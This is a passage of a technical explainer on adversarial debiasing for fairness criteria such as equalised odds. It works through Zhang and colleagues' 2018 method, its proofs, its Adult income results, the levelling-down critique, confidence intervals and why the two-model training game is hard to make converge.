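The adversary that Zhang and colleagues published in 2018 receives only the finished prediction and, when the aim is equalised odds, the true outcome. These are the quantities that the criterion restricts, so the adversary tests the criterion directly. The method protects only that one predictor, but it works with any model trained by gradients, including a logistic regression with no hidden layers. Later papers call the method adversarial debiasing.

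Physicists had used an output adversary two years earlier. In *Learning to Pivot with Adversarial Networks* (2016), Louppe, Kagan and Cranmer wanted classifiers for particle collisions whose scores did not depend on imprecisely known experimental conditions. They pointed out that the same training would enforce fairness with respect to a continuous attribute. Zhang and colleagues added the true outcome as an input to the adversary and changed the predictor's training step.

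### What the adversary receives

The table lists what the adversary receives for each criterion:

| Criterion | Adversary's input | Adversary's training examples | What it can learn without the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Ŷ | Everyone | The size of each group |
| Equalised odds | Ŷ and Y | Everyone | Each group's share of the people with each outcome |
| Equal opportunity | Ŷ | Only people with Y = 1 | Each group's share of the people with Y = 1 |

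Here Ŷ is the predictor's raw output, not its yes-or-no decision.

In the earlier example of 200 borrowers, 50 of the 70 who repaid belong to group A, as do 50 of the 130 who defaulted. An adversary that knows only the true outcome can therefore estimate the chance of group A at 71% for a repayer and 38% for a defaulter. The predictor is penalised only for how much its prediction improves on these estimates.

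The lender's original predictor gives the adversary information about group membership beyond what the true outcome gives. Among repayers, group A makes up 77% of those it approves (40 of 52) and 56% of those it rejects (10 of 18). The corrected predictor approves 80% of repayers and 20% of defaulters in both groups. It gives the adversary no extra information, as equalised odds requires, because group A makes up 71% of both approved repayers (40 of 56) and rejected repayers (10 of 14), and 38% of both approved and rejected defaulters.

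If the adversary did not see the true outcome, it could still use the corrected predictor's decisions to help predict group membership, because group A makes up 61% of all approved borrowers and 42% of all rejected ones. The resulting penalty would push the predictor towards equal approval rates.

The adversary's success therefore has to be compared with how well Y alone predicts the group. *Auditing and Enforcing Conditional Fairness via Optimal Transport* (2024) discusses the same problem for a related criterion that conditions on legitimate features, such as qualifications, instead of the true outcome. An adversary that failed completely would prove that the criterion holds, but it cannot fail completely if the features it receives are correlated with the group.

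### The predictor's update

Write g for the gradient of the predictor's own loss L_P and h for the gradient of the adversary's loss L_A, both taken with respect to the predictor's weights W. The adversary's weights follow ordinary gradient descent on L_A. The predictor's weights follow

W ← W − η(g − proj_h g − αh), where proj_h g = (g·h / h·h) h.

The product g·h multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds the results. The projection, proj_h g, is the part of g that lies along h, and is set to zero if h is zero. Subtracting it removes any effect that improving accuracy would have on the adversary's loss. The last term, αh, raises the adversary's loss, with α setting the strength.

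Suppose the predictor has two weights, with g = (1, 3) and h = (2, 1). Then g·h = 2 + 3 = 5 and h·h = 4 + 1 = 5, so the projection of g onto h is (2, 1). The table compares four possible updates with η = 0.1 and α = 0.5. A small step changes each loss by approximately the dot product of that loss's gradient and the step.

| Update direction | Change in weights | Change in predictor's loss | Change in adversary's loss |
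|---|---|---|---|
| g | (−0.1, −0.3) | −1.00 | −0.50 |
| g − αh | (0, −0.25) | −0.75 | −0.25 |
| g − proj_h g | (0.1, −0.2) | −0.50 | 0 |
| g − proj_h g − αh | (0.2, −0.15) | −0.25 | +0.25 |

In the second row, which is gradient reversal, the adversary's loss still falls, so the step makes the group easier to predict even though the update includes a penalty for that. Zhang and colleagues introduced the projection to prevent this. They kept the αh term because the projection alone would never push the adversary's loss up, and noise from small training batches would probably end up lowering it.

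The formula can also be written as g − (α + g·h / h·h)h, which is gradient reversal with a strength that the program recalculates at every step. In the example, the strength is 1.5.

The projection also affects where training can stop. Without it, the predictor's weights can settle where g = αh, so that the gain in accuracy from a small change balances the reduction in fairness. The prediction may still contain information about the group at that point, and α determines how much. With the projection, what remains of g is perpendicular to h and cannot cancel αh, so the weights can settle only where h shrinks to zero.

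The projection removes the component of g along h even when that component would serve both aims. If g were (−3, 1) and h were still (2, 1), an ordinary step along g would lower the predictor's loss by 1.0 and raise the adversary's by 0.5. The full formula would lower the predictor's loss by only 0.75 and raise the adversary's by only 0.25.

Later work does not always include the projection. Fairlearn's *Adversarial Mitigation*, the documentation for a current open-source version, keeps both extra terms. *General Post-Processing Framework for Fairness Adjustment of Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes adversarial debiasing without the projection. Roh, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *FR-Train*, left it out because it made training less stable in their experiments, but they did not report measurements of the difference. Two papers that report results for "adversarial debiasing" may therefore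 have used different algorithms.

### Why a defeated adversary implies equal error rates

The proof uses entropy, which here means the lowest average log-loss any guesser can achieve. H(Z) is the entropy of the group label when the guesser knows nothing, H(Z | Y) when the guesser knows the outcome, and H(Z | Ŷ, Y) when the guesser knows the prediction and the outcome. For the 200 borrowers and the lender's original predictor, the three values are 0.693, 0.642 and 0.629.

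An adversary that receives Ŷ and Y does best by reporting each group's true share among people with the same prediction and the same outcome. Its loss is then exactly H(Z | Ŷ, Y). Extra information can never increase the lowest achievable loss, so

H(Z | Ŷ, Y) ≤ H(Z | Y).

The two sides are equal only if the prediction leaves all of those shares unchanged, meaning Ŷ is independent of Z given Y. The predictor therefore satisfies equalised odds if the best possible adversary has a loss of H(Z | Y). The corrected predictor meets this condition because its H(Z | Ŷ, Y) is also 0.642. Removing Y throughout gives the corresponding proof for demographic parity, with H(Z) as the target.

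This part of the argument is sound, and it needs no assumption about the shape of the loss. But it describes a state that training might never reach. Zhang and colleagues have a separate argument that training, if it converges, ends there. Let W* and U* be the weights at which the predictor and the adversary settle. Let W₀ be predictor weights that give everyone the same output, and U₀ the weights of the best adversary that ignores the prediction. Then

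L_A(W*, U₀) ≥ L_A(W*, U*) ≥ L_A(W₀, U*) ≥ L_A(W₀, U₀) = L_A(W*, U₀).

The first inequality holds because the adversary has reached its lowest loss against W*. The second holds because no change to the predictor, including a move to W₀, would increase the adversary's loss. The third holds because, against a constant output, no adversary does better than one that ignores it. The final equality holds because an adversary that ignores the prediction has the same loss whatever the predictor does. The chain begins and ends with the same number, so all its terms are equal, and the adversary gains nothing from the prediction. If U₀ makes full use of the outcome, that number is H(Z | Y), and equalised odds follows.

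No step in the chain involves accuracy. A predictor that approves everyone would satisfy the conclusion, so any accuracy in the final model must come from g.

### An adversary that can copy a decision

The proof requires the best possible adversary. For binary outcomes and groups, Zhang and colleagues designed a small one:

s = σ((1 + |c|) σ⁻¹(ŷ))

score for Z = w · [s, sy, s(1 − y)] + b

Here σ is the logistic function, σ⁻¹ is its inverse, and training adjusts c, w and b. The first line lets the adversary approximate a cut-off at 50%. With c = 0, s is the predicted probability. With c = 9, a prediction of 0.60 becomes 0.98 and a prediction of 0.40 becomes 0.02. As c grows, s approaches 1 for everyone above the cut-off and 0 for everyone below it, but stays smooth enough to provide a gradient. Error rates depend on decisions, so an adversary without this ability might fail to detect a difference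 that appears only after the cut-off. The 1 in (1 + |c|) keeps the multiplier from reaching zero. At zero, s would no longer depend on the prediction, and it might be hard for training to leave that state.

The second line is meant to let the adversary treat the two outcomes differently. As printed, the formula has no term for y alone, so it cannot exploit every departure from equalised odds, although Zhang and colleagues considered the design powerful enough to do so. When s is 0, the score is b whatever the outcome, so the adversary must give the same estimate for rejected repayers and rejected defaulters. In the lender's original table, group A makes up 56% of rejected repayers and 36% of rejected defaulters. Although w has three entries, s is the sum of sy and s(1 − y), so the formula has only three independent numbers, counting b, for four combinations of decision and outcome.

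The omission would distort training. Against the corrected predictor, which satisfies equalised odds exactly, the printed adversary's lowest possible loss is 0.656 when it reads the decisions. If the predictor rejected everyone, that loss would rise to 0.693. Training would therefore reward rejections that do not make error rates more equal. A separate weight on y would remove the problem.

### Which assumptions fail

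The convergence argument assumes that L_A is convex in the adversary's weights and concave in the predictor's. Convexity means that an adversary that can't improve through small changes has found the best weights available. Concavity gives the same guarantee for a predictor trying to raise the adversary's loss. Zhang and colleagues concede in a footnote that most uses of neural networks do not meet these conditions, but argue that any proof would need them.

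Concavity fails even without neural networks. Suppose the predictor's output is a weighted sum of the inputs and the adversary is a logistic regression on that output. The adversary's score is then linear in the predictor's weights. Log-loss is convex in the score, so it is also convex in those weights, but the proof requires it to be concave. Without concavity, the second inequality in the chain can fail. The predictor may settle on weights where small changes don't hide the group any better, even though very different weights would.

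Convergence is also an assumption. Zhang and colleagues warn that the wrong settings can make training diverge quickly. Louppe and colleagues' proof avoids the concavity condition by assuming that both networks can represent any function, but they acknowledge that they have no proof of convergence when the adversary takes only a limited number of steps between the predictor's updates.

Defeating an adversary that is weaker than the best possible one supports a weaker conclusion. Zhang and colleagues analyse an adversary restricted to linear least-squares regression. Defeating it shows only that the prediction has no linear relationship with Z once Y is known, so a nonlinear relationship could remain.

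The last requirement is enough data, because this proof, like the one for representations, concerns a whole population. If few people in the smaller group have Y = 1, the adversary learns little about how the predictor treats them.

### The synthetic example

Zhang and colleagues first tested the method on the toy case described earlier, in which the predictor learned to give the group label r a negative weight. The way the data were generated explains the weights. A coin toss sets r to 0 or 1. A hidden quantity v follows a normal distribution with mean r and variance 1. Two measurements of v, called u and w, each add independent noise with variance 1. The outcome Y is 1 if w is positive, and the predictor receives r and u.

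For a person with known u and r, w has mean (u + r)/2 and variance 1.5. Ordinary training produces a logistic function of roughly 0.7u + 0.7r, which is close to the probability that w is positive given u and r. The group label r gets as much weight as the measurement u because it is equally informative about v.

With the adversary added, training aimed for demographic parity. Since u averages r in each group, u − r has the same distribution in both, and a predictor based on u − r alone satisfies parity exactly. The most accurate predictor of that kind is close to a logistic function of 0.64(u − r) + 0.64. Training arrived at 0.6u − 0.6r + 0.6, which is close to this optimum.

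The subtraction can reverse the ranking of individuals. Of two people with u = 1, the one with r = 0 has a 66% chance of a positive outcome and the one with r = 1 has a 79% chance. The adversarially trained predictor gives the first person 77% and the second 65%.

The example concerns parity, but the way the data are generated also determines the error rates. The base rates are 50% for r = 0 and 76% for r = 1, so parity and equalised odds conflict here too. The table gives the error rates for three decision rules. The first two apply a 50% cut-off to the trained predictors, and the third, which Zhang and colleagues did not test, subtracts less of r.

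| Predict Y = 1 when | True positive rate, r = 0 | True positive rate, r = 1 | False positive rate, r = 0 | False positive rate, r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u + r > 0 (ordinary training) | 67% | 96% | 33% | 80% |
| u − r > −1 (trained for parity) | 89% | 83% | 63% | 53% |
| u − 0.7r > 0 | 67% | 67% | 33% | 32% |

Training for parity greatly reduces the differences in error rates but overshoots, so people with r = 0 now have the higher rates. Making the rates nearly equal at this cut-off also requires a negative weight on the group label, but a smaller one. Part of the difference in u between the groups reflects a real difference in outcomes, which equalised odds allows the predictor to use.

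The test was easy because each model had only a few weights and a simple subtraction was enough to remove the group difference. Zhang and colleagues separately used the Adult income data to examine whether error rates become equal on real records.

### An output adversary as a penalty

Madras and colleagues use an adversary that reads the representation, but they noticed in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* that an adversary that sees only outputs can learn very little. Suppose it sees only the yes-or-no decision and the true outcome, and is trained to maximise their balanced score. Within each outcome class, it can either ignore the decision, which scores zero, or use the decision to guess the group, as in the proof of their bound. Its best score in each class is then the absolute difference between the groups' approval rates, and adding the two classes gives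 the equalised odds gap.

For an output adversary, then, the bound becomes an equality, and training against the best possible one amounts to minimising

L_P + γ × (equalised odds gap),

where γ sets the weight of the penalty. Anyone who can calculate the gap could add it to the loss directly and leave out the second network. In the health-records experiment described earlier, the output adversary and a conventional fairness penalty did about equally well on the ten new tasks.

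Zhang and colleagues' adversary uses log-loss, which leads to a different penalty. Roh and colleagues proved that the best log-loss adversary gives the predictor a penalty equal to

I(Z; Ŷ | Y) = H(Z | Y) − H(Z | Ŷ, Y).

This is the conditional mutual information, the amount by which the prediction improves the best guess of the group once the outcome is known. It is zero exactly when equalised odds holds. For the lender's original predictor it is 0.0134.

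A penalty on the gap itself stays equally sensitive to changes in the error rates until they are equal, whereas the log-loss penalty becomes less sensitive as the rates approach each other. If the lender closed half of each difference in error rates, the gap would fall from 0.30 to 0.15, but the mutual information would fall by about three quarters, to 0.0033. With a fixed α and no projection, a small loss of accuracy can therefore stop the predictor short of equality under the log-loss penalty.

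### What is left of the case for an adversary

Error rates depend on counts, so a usable penalty needs a smooth substitute, which may miss some differences between groups. *Responsible Quantum Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* tested a penalty for equalised odds, both alone and alongside a gradient-reversed adversary. The penalty used the average predicted probability for each group within each true class, but decisions can differ even when these averages are equal. For example, if a lender's model gives everyone who would repay in group A a repayment probability of 0.6, and gives half of those in group B 0.9 and the other half 0.3, both averages are 0.6. With a 50% cut-off, the lender approves all of the repayers in group A and half of those in group B. An adversary that receives individual predictions can detect this difference if it is flexible enough.

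The argument for an adversary is stronger when the protected attribute is a number, such as age, because unfairness can no longer be measured by subtracting one group's rate from another's. Zhang and colleagues say their method applies to such attributes without modification. Their example used word analogies of the form "he is to she as doctor is to what?", which a model answers by adding and subtracting lists of numbers that represent words. The protected attribute was how far the correct answer lay along a direction associated with gender. Before adversarial training, the closest answers included "nurse", "nanny" and "maid". Afterwards "nurse" remained first, followed by "obstetrician" and "pediatrician". The model had learned to remove a direction about 55 degrees from the gender direction, whereas complete success would have meant an angle near zero.

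The adversary in that example tried to predict a number, and the usual loss for that task is squared error. *A Fair Pricing Model via Adversarial Learning* (Grari, Charpentier and Detyniecki, 2022) showed that defeating a squared-error adversary guarantees only that the average value of the protected attribute is the same at every level of the prediction. Suppose an insurer charges a high price to equal numbers of 20-year-olds and 60-year-olds and a low price to 40-year-olds. The average age is 40 at both prices, so the adversary can do no better than guess 40 for everyone, even though the price reveals exactly who is 40. This problem does not arise with two groups coded 0 and 1, because the average then determines the whole distribution. Fairlearn uses squared error for numerical attributes, so its version has this weakness.

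At least two remedies exist, and both make the adversary more elaborate. Louppe and colleagues had it estimate the full distribution of the attribute as a mixture of five normal curves. In their synthetic test, the classifier's scores became almost independent of an attribute that shifted the centre of one class. The classifier could not be both fully accurate and fully independent of the attribute on those data, so a weight λ set the balance between the two. Grari and colleagues instead trained two networks to find the function of the prediction and the function of the attribute that correlate most strongly. In the insurance example, the distance of a customer's age from 40 correlates perfectly with the price, so this adversary would detect the dependence. For equalised odds, when the outcome is a number of insurance claims, they use a separate pair of networks for each number of claims.

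The remaining advantage of using an adversary is that nobody has to devise a measure of unfairness for each new type of outcome or attribute, though resampling the sensitive attribute is a competing approach. *Achieving Equalized Odds by Resampling Sensitive Attributes* (Romano, Bates and Candès, 2020) gives each person a substitute attribute, drawn so that it satisfies equalised odds by construction. It then penalises the predictor for differences between the real data and the data with substitutes, and uses the same substitutes in a formal statistical test for violations. *FairICP* (Lai and Guan, 2025) extends this idea to protect several attributes at once. It shuffles the attributes in a way that preserves their relationship to the outcome, and still trains the predictor adversarially.

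## What the 2018 income experiment showed

Zhang and colleagues tested their method for equalised odds on the Adult income data, with sex as the protected attribute. The predictor was a logistic regression that received every feature except the survey weight, so its inputs included sex itself, marital status and a relationship field with values such as "wife". The adversary was the small one described above, which takes the prediction and the true income class as inputs. They trained the predictor once with the adversary and once without, and published the counts for the 16,281 people in the test set.

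| | Women, without adversary | Women, with adversary | Men, without adversary | Men, with adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High earners identified | 325 | 327 | 2,062 | 1,840 |
| High earners missed | 265 | 263 | 1,194 | 1,416 |
| Low earners labelled high | 120 | 313 | 697 | 533 |
| Low earners identified | 4,711 | 4,518 | 6,907 | 7,071 |
| False negative rate | 0.4492 | 0.4458 | 0.3667 | 0.4349 |
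| False positive rate | 0.0248 | 0.0647 | 0.0917 | 0.0701 |

Adversarial training reduced accuracy from 86.0% to 84.5%, adding 249 mistakes. It also reduced the difference between men and women in false positive rates from 6.7 percentage points to 0.5, and in false negative rates from 8.2 points to 1.1. The equalised odds gap, taken as the sum of the two differences, fell from 14.9 points to 1.6. Zhang and colleagues describe this as equality of odds "to within 1%", although the false negative difference was slightly larger, at 1.09 points.

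### Who gained and who lost

Without the adversary, the predictor missed 45% of high-earning women and 37% of high-earning men. With it, the predictor correctly identified two more of the women and 222 fewer of the men. The gap in false negative rates shrank by 7.16 points, but about 95% of that reduction came from worse results for men, whose rate rose by 6.82 points while the women's fell by 0.34. Correctly identifying 49 more high-earning women would have closed the original gap without changing the results for men.

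Among low earners, the women's false positive rate rose by 4.0 percentage points and the men's fell by 2.2, which brought the two rates closer together. Whether a false positive hurts the person depends on what the prediction is for. A bank that mistakes a low earner for a high earner might send them a credit card offer, while a tax office that makes the same mistake might audit them.

Of the 249 extra mistakes the predictor made with the adversary, 191 were on women. Accuracy on women fell from 92.9% to 89.4%, barely above the 89.1% that a rule labelling every woman a low earner would achieve. Accuracy on men fell only from 82.6% to 82.1%. Positive predictions also became much less reliable for women. Among the women whom the predictor labelled high earners, the share who really were fell from 73% to 51%. Among the men, it rose from 75% to 78%.

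Oddly, the predictor labelled 195 more women as high earners but correctly identified only two more. Lowering the cut-off for women in the original model would very probably have done better, because women just below a 50% cut-off have an estimated chance of high income not far below 50%. The adversary seems to have changed which women the predictor ranked highest and made the ranking less accurate.

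The difference in positive prediction rates between men and women fell from 17.2 percentage points to 10.0. This gap could not have disappeared under equalised odds, because men and women have different base rates.

### Levelling down

*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) criticises methods that equalise groups by making people worse off, which it calls "levelling down". It argues that many current fairness measures have this effect, and traces the problem to a habit of defining fairness as reducing gaps between groups while losing as little accuracy as possible.

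The 2018 counts illustrate the objection to levelling down. Before the adversarial training, a high-earning woman could complain that the predictor was more likely to overlook her than a man with the same income. After it, she no longer has that complaint, but her chance of being overlooked has only fallen from 44.9% to 44.6%, and 222 men have lost out. If equality matters because it helps the people who were worse off, this equality has very little value.

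Philosophers have argued about the same objection to equality in general. The standard example is a world where some people are blind and others can see. Blinding everyone would make that world more equal, but according to the objection it would not be an improvement in any respect. In *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, Larry Temkin accepts that blinding everyone would be wrong but denies that nothing would be gained. He argues that the objection gets its force from the assumption that one situation cannot be worse than another in any respect unless it is worse for someone. He rejects this assumption with a case in which sinners end up better off than saints. He thinks this outcome is worse in terms of justice, even if the saints lose nothing and never learn of it. He concludes that equality matters to some extent but is not all that matters.

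A defender of the 2018 result does not have to go that far, because some benefits are scarce. Suppose a bank gives out 1,000 offers at random among the people labelled high earners. Without the adversary, there are 3,204 such people, and a high-earning woman has a 17.2% chance of an offer, against 19.8% for a high-earning man. With the adversary, there are 3,013, and the chances are 18.4% for the woman and 18.8% for the man. The men's loss helps high-earning women here because fewer people compete for the offers. A defender can also argue that an institution owes people equal treatment whether or not it improves the overall outcome. On that view, a public agency wrongs women if it overlooks them more often than men, and stops doing so when the rates match.

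These replies support equality, but they don't show that it had to be reached this way. Suppose the predictor had left the men's results alone and brought the women to the men's original error rates. It would have identified 374 high-earning women, 49 more than before, and wrongly labelled 443 low-earning women, 323 more than before. Both differences in error rates would have been close to zero, and overall accuracy would have been 84.3%, nearly the same as Zhang and colleagues' 84.5%. Only 13% of the additional women labelled high earners would have had to be high earners, which doesn't look difficult for a predictor that can rank women at all. No high earner would have been worse off, but low-earning women would have been if a false positive is a burden in the application.

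The method does not favour improving results for women over worsening them for men. The adversary's loss depends on whether the prediction separates the groups, so either change can work equally well. Which one happens depends on the predictor's own loss and the path of training. Preventing levelling down would require a further constraint, such as a minimum true positive rate for every group.

### How equal the error rates are

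The test set contains only 590 high-earning women, so the measured difference in false negative rates is imprecise. Its standard error, the typical size of the error due to the luck of who is in the test set, is

√(0.4458 × 0.5542 / 590 + 0.4349 × 0.5651 / 3,256) = 0.022,

or 2.2 percentage points. The first term, for women, contributes about 85% of the variance, so testing on more men would hardly help. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.09 − 4.36 to 1.09 + 4.36, or roughly −3 to +5 points, where a positive number means that the predictor misses more women. The false positive difference is more precise, because there are thousands of low earners of each sex. The men's rate is higher by 0.5 points, with an interval from −0.4 to +1.4.

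Zhang and colleagues tested each difference for statistical significance and obtained p-values of 0.62 for high earners and 0.25 for low earners. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the true rates were equal. By convention, a difference is significant when its p-value is below 0.05, so neither difference was significant. They offered this as evidence that the model nearly satisfies equalised odds.

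But a non-significant difference can mean either that the true difference is small or that the sample is too small to detect it. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, call confusing the two one of the most widespread misinterpretations in science. The second is a serious possibility here, because a test with a standard error of 2.2 points would miss a true 4-point difference in false negative rates more often than not.

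A smaller test set would make it more obvious that a non-significant difference doesn't show equality. With a tenth of the data, including 59 high-earning women, the standard error would be about 7 points. The original predictor's 8.2-point difference in false negative rates would then be non-significant, with a p-value of about 0.24, and someone using the same reasoning would conclude that the rates were equal before any adversarial training. With the full test set, the 95% interval for that difference is about 4 to 13 points, so there is little doubt that the original predictor treated high-earning men and women differently.

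The inference is still in use. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) proposes an audit that issues a "certificate of fairness" when the confidence region for the differences between groups contains zero. Its intervals may well be more accurate than older ones, but a wide interval is more likely to contain zero than a narrow one, so a company with little data on a minority could obtain the certificate more easily. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues, 2024) treats the choice of what to presume as a question about the burden of proof. An "optimist" presumes that a model is fair until the data show otherwise, and a "pessimist" presumes that it is unfair.

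Researchers who claim that two rates are equal to within 1% should have to show it, and Lakens (2017) recommends a way to do so in *Equivalence Tests*. They first choose a margin below which a difference would not matter. They then run two tests, one to rule out a true difference above the margin and one to rule out a true difference equally far below zero. If both tests succeed at the 5% level, the rates count as equivalent. Tomek and colleagues explain that this is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the margin.

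| Difference between men and women | Estimate | 90% confidence interval | Inside ±1 point? |
|---|---|---|---|
| False negative rate (women minus men) | 1.1 points | −2.6 to +4.7 | No |
| False positive rate (men minus women) | 0.5 points | −0.2 to +1.3 | No |

Neither interval fits within a one-point margin. The data would support equivalence within 5 points for false negatives and 1.5 points for false positives, if someone had chosen those margins in advance. To show that false negative rates are equal to within one point, the test set would need about 7,900 high-earning women, and proportionally more of everyone else, even if the observed difference were exactly zero.

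Himmelreich and colleagues prefer to ask whether results are good enough for every group, rather than whether they are equal. Their pessimist's measure is the highest level of performance that the data show every group exceeds, allowing for chance. They illustrate it with accuracy, but it also works for true positive rates. Applied to the 2018 predictor's true positive rates, the measure is 51.7% without the adversary and 52.1% with it. The women's rate determines both figures, and by this standard the adversarial training made almost no difference to high earners.

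All these intervals treat the trained predictor as fixed and cover only sampling variation in the test set. Zhang and colleagues report a single run on a single split of the data. A different random start or split could have produced a predictor with different true error rates, and Beutel and colleagues had found that results could vary widely between runs. Zhang and colleagues also changed the training schedule before arriving at the published model, because earlier models often ended up closer to demographic parity than to equalised odds. They mention no separate validation data for that choice. If they judged the schedules by their results on the test set, the published differences are probably smaller than new data would show.

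*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) notes that ignoring estimation error can lead auditors to mistake random variation for bias or miss real harm. Publishing a confidence interval for each difference would directly address this. Because Zhang and colleagues published their full counts, anyone can calculate the intervals for their predictor.

### The comparison with the 2017 method

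Zhang and colleagues also compared their method's error rates with those of the representation adversary that Beutel and colleagues tested on Adult a year earlier. They concluded that their method equalised the rates better, although the earlier one had lower false negative rates overall. The figures they give for the earlier method differ from those Beutel and colleagues published.

| | Difference in false positive rates | Difference in false negative rates |
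|---|---|---|
| No adversary, according to Beutel and colleagues | 0.1076 | 0.0589 |
| No adversary, according to Zhang and colleagues | 0.0675 | 0.1177 |
| With adversary, according to Zhang and colleagues | 0.1470 | 0.0698 |

Swapping the two columns, in case they were mislabelled, brings the baselines closer but does not make them match. The positive prediction rates also disagree. Given the proportions of high and low earners in the 2018 test set, the error rates Zhang and colleagues list for the earlier baseline imply a difference of about 6 points between men and women, but Beutel and colleagues measured 19. Zhang and colleagues do not explain where their figures come from.

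Even with correct figures, the comparison with Beutel and colleagues would not be like for like, because they used a different predictor, test set and cut-off, and did not give their adversary the true outcome as an input. A fair test of the two adversaries would need the same predictor, the same data split and repeated runs of both.

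## Why the two-model game is hard to train

Zhang and colleagues proved where training ends if it converges, but they call their method "touchy" and leave open how to make it converge. Orgad and Belinkov (2022), in *BLIND*, tried adversarial training on language models early in their project and found it "highly unstable and impractical". Ordinary training has one loss, and a small enough step down the gradient lowers it. With an adversary, each network's step also changes the other's loss, so no single quantity is guaranteed to fall.

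### Circling the solution

The smallest example of the difficulty has one weight on each side:

min over x, max over y, of xy.

The variable x can stand for how far the predictor's scores lean towards group A (or group B, if x is negative), and y for the weight the adversary puts on the score. The adversary gains when x and y have the same sign. The solution is x = y = 0, where the scores lean towards neither group and the adversary gives them no weight. This is called a saddle point because neither model can gain by changing its value alone.

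The gradient steps are x ← x − ηy and y ← y + ηx. The table starts from x = 1, y = 0 with η = 0.5. In the simultaneous version, both updates use the old values, and in the alternating version, the adversary's update uses the predictor's new value.

| Step | Simultaneous (x, y) | Distance from solution | Alternating (x, y) | Distance from solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1.00, 0.00) | 1.00 | (1.00, 0.00) | 1.00 |
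| 1 | (1.00, 0.50) | 1.12 | (1.00, 0.50) | 1.12 |
| 2 | (0.75, 1.00) | 1.25 | (0.75, 0.88) | 1.15 |
| 3 | (0.25, 1.38) | 1.40 | (0.31, 1.03) | 1.08 |
| 4 | (−0.44, 1.50) | 1.56 | (−0.20, 0.93) | 0.95 |

When the predictor has removed its lean, the adversary's weight is large, so the next update carries x past zero. The scores then lean towards group B, the adversary has to reverse its weight, and the cycle repeats. When both models update simultaneously, each step multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by 1 + η², so a smaller step size η slows the outward spiral but doesn't reverse it. When they alternate, they circle the equilibrium at a roughly constant distance.

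*Negative Stepsizes Make Gradient-Descent-Ascent Converge* (Shugart and Altschuler, 2025) explains that no schedule of ordinary, non-negative step sizes converges on problems of this type. The average position over many loops approaches the solution, and some older guarantees cover only that average. This is little help with neural networks, because averaging the weights of many snapshots can produce a nonsensical model.

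The toy problem is harder than real training in one respect, because it omits the damping that comes from the adversary's log-loss curving upwards on either side of its best weight. Adding this curvature to the example gives xy − (k/2)y², where k measures the curvature. Each step of size η then multiplies the squared distance from the origin by about 1 − ηk + η² (for k below 2), so the spiral shrinks if η is smaller than k. With k = 0.2, a step size of 0.5 still increases the distance by about 7% a step, while a step size of 0.1 reduces it by about 0.5%. This is a reason to train with small steps, although the damping is weak when predictions vary little from person to person.

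Shugart and Altschuler's stranger fix is to take some steps backwards. In the first step the predictor moves normally and the adversary moves the wrong way, and in the second they swap. From (1, 0) with a step size of 0.5, the pair moves to (1, −0.5) and then (0.75, 0). Every two steps cut the distance to (0, 0) by a quarter. They proved that schedules of this kind converge on the toy problem and, with a modified schedule, on smooth problems that are convex for one side and concave for the other. The fairness game does not meet that condition even when both models are logistic regressions, so the proof does not cover it.

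### An adversary that lags behind

The guarantees described earlier need the best possible adversary. In practice, the predictor trains against an adversary that is always a few steps out of date and may also be too small to find every difference between the groups.

A strong adversary gives the encoder a weak gradient, and a poor one gives it an uninformative gradient. Knobbout (2022), in *Adversarial Learned Fair Representations using Dampening and Stacking*, adds that a poor adversary's gradient tends to be steep, so the encoder takes its largest steps when the gradient is least informative. Training the adversary for longer between the encoder's updates makes the gradient more informative but weaker.

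Knobbout's remedy, called dampening, scales the encoder's step by how much the adversary knows:

(adversary's accuracy − accuracy of always guessing the larger group) / (1 − accuracy of always guessing the larger group).

If 60% of a batch belongs to one group and the adversary is right 70% of the time, the factor is (0.7 − 0.6)/(1 − 0.6) = 0.25. If the adversary does no better than always guessing the larger group, the encoder does not update.

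This works only if the unfairness changes the adversary's best prediction, and in the 2018 income experiment it often didn't. Among high earners, men made up 86% of those the original predictor labelled high and 82% of those it labelled low. An adversary that saw only the label would predict "man" for all of them, so the factor would be zero and training would not push the predictor to close a gap of 8 percentage points. Knobbout designed the method for demographic parity, where group differences are often larger.

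*Adversarial Representation Learning With Closed-Form Solvers* (2021) removes the lag. Its adversary is a kernel ridge regression, a flexible kind of regression whose best weights can be calculated with a formula. The encoder therefore always trains against the best adversary of that type, though a different type might detect more about group membership.

Theoretical results still tend to assume that training succeeds. *General Post-Processing Framework for Fairness Adjustment of Machine Learning Models* compares adversarial debiasing with an alternative, but its results require every model to reach the best weights in its class.

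### Settling near demographic parity

Zhang and colleagues gave their adversary the true outcome, but without further changes, training often produced something closer to demographic parity. They attribute this to local minima (settings of the weights that no small change improves) but don't explain why those minima should be closer to parity.

A likely reason is the order in which the adversary learns. High earners are more often men, so the true outcome, Y, helps the adversary infer a person's sex. The prediction correlates with Y, and until the adversary has learned to rely on Y itself, it uses the prediction instead, as if it had never received Y. The predictor then equalises the rates of positive predictions between the sexes. Training may converge there before the adversary has learned to separate what the prediction reveals about sex from what Y already reveals, which equalised odds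 depends on.

The adversary's printed formula, which lacks a separate weight for the true outcome, would make this worse.

### How little the adversary has to work with

The counts published in 2018 can be used to calculate how much an adversary could gain from the unfairness that Zhang and colleagues set out to remove, a calculation they did not make. The original predictor missed 44.9% of high-earning women and 36.7% of high-earning men. Suppose the adversary's only inputs are the predictor's yes-or-no decision and the fact that the person is a high earner. The table shows the adversary's uncertainty about the person's sex, measured as entropy in nats, the unit of log-loss with natural logarithms.

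| High earners in the test set | Number | Women | Uncertainty about sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3,846 | 15.3% | 0.4286 |
| Labelled high | 2,387 | 13.6% | 0.3979 |
| Labelled low | 1,459 | 18.2% | 0.4739 |

The average uncertainty once the decision is known is

(2,387 × 0.3979 + 1,459 × 0.4739) / 3,846 = 0.4267.

Using the decision can lower the adversary's loss by at most 0.4286 − 0.4267, or about 0.002 nats, which is the mutual information between the decision and sex among high earners. This is less than half a percent of the adversary's uncertainty, even though most people would call the gap between the sexes serious.

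An approximation shows why the number is so small. If p is the women's share, q the share labelled high and Δ the difference in error rates, the information is close to

p(1 − p)Δ² / (2q(1 − q)).

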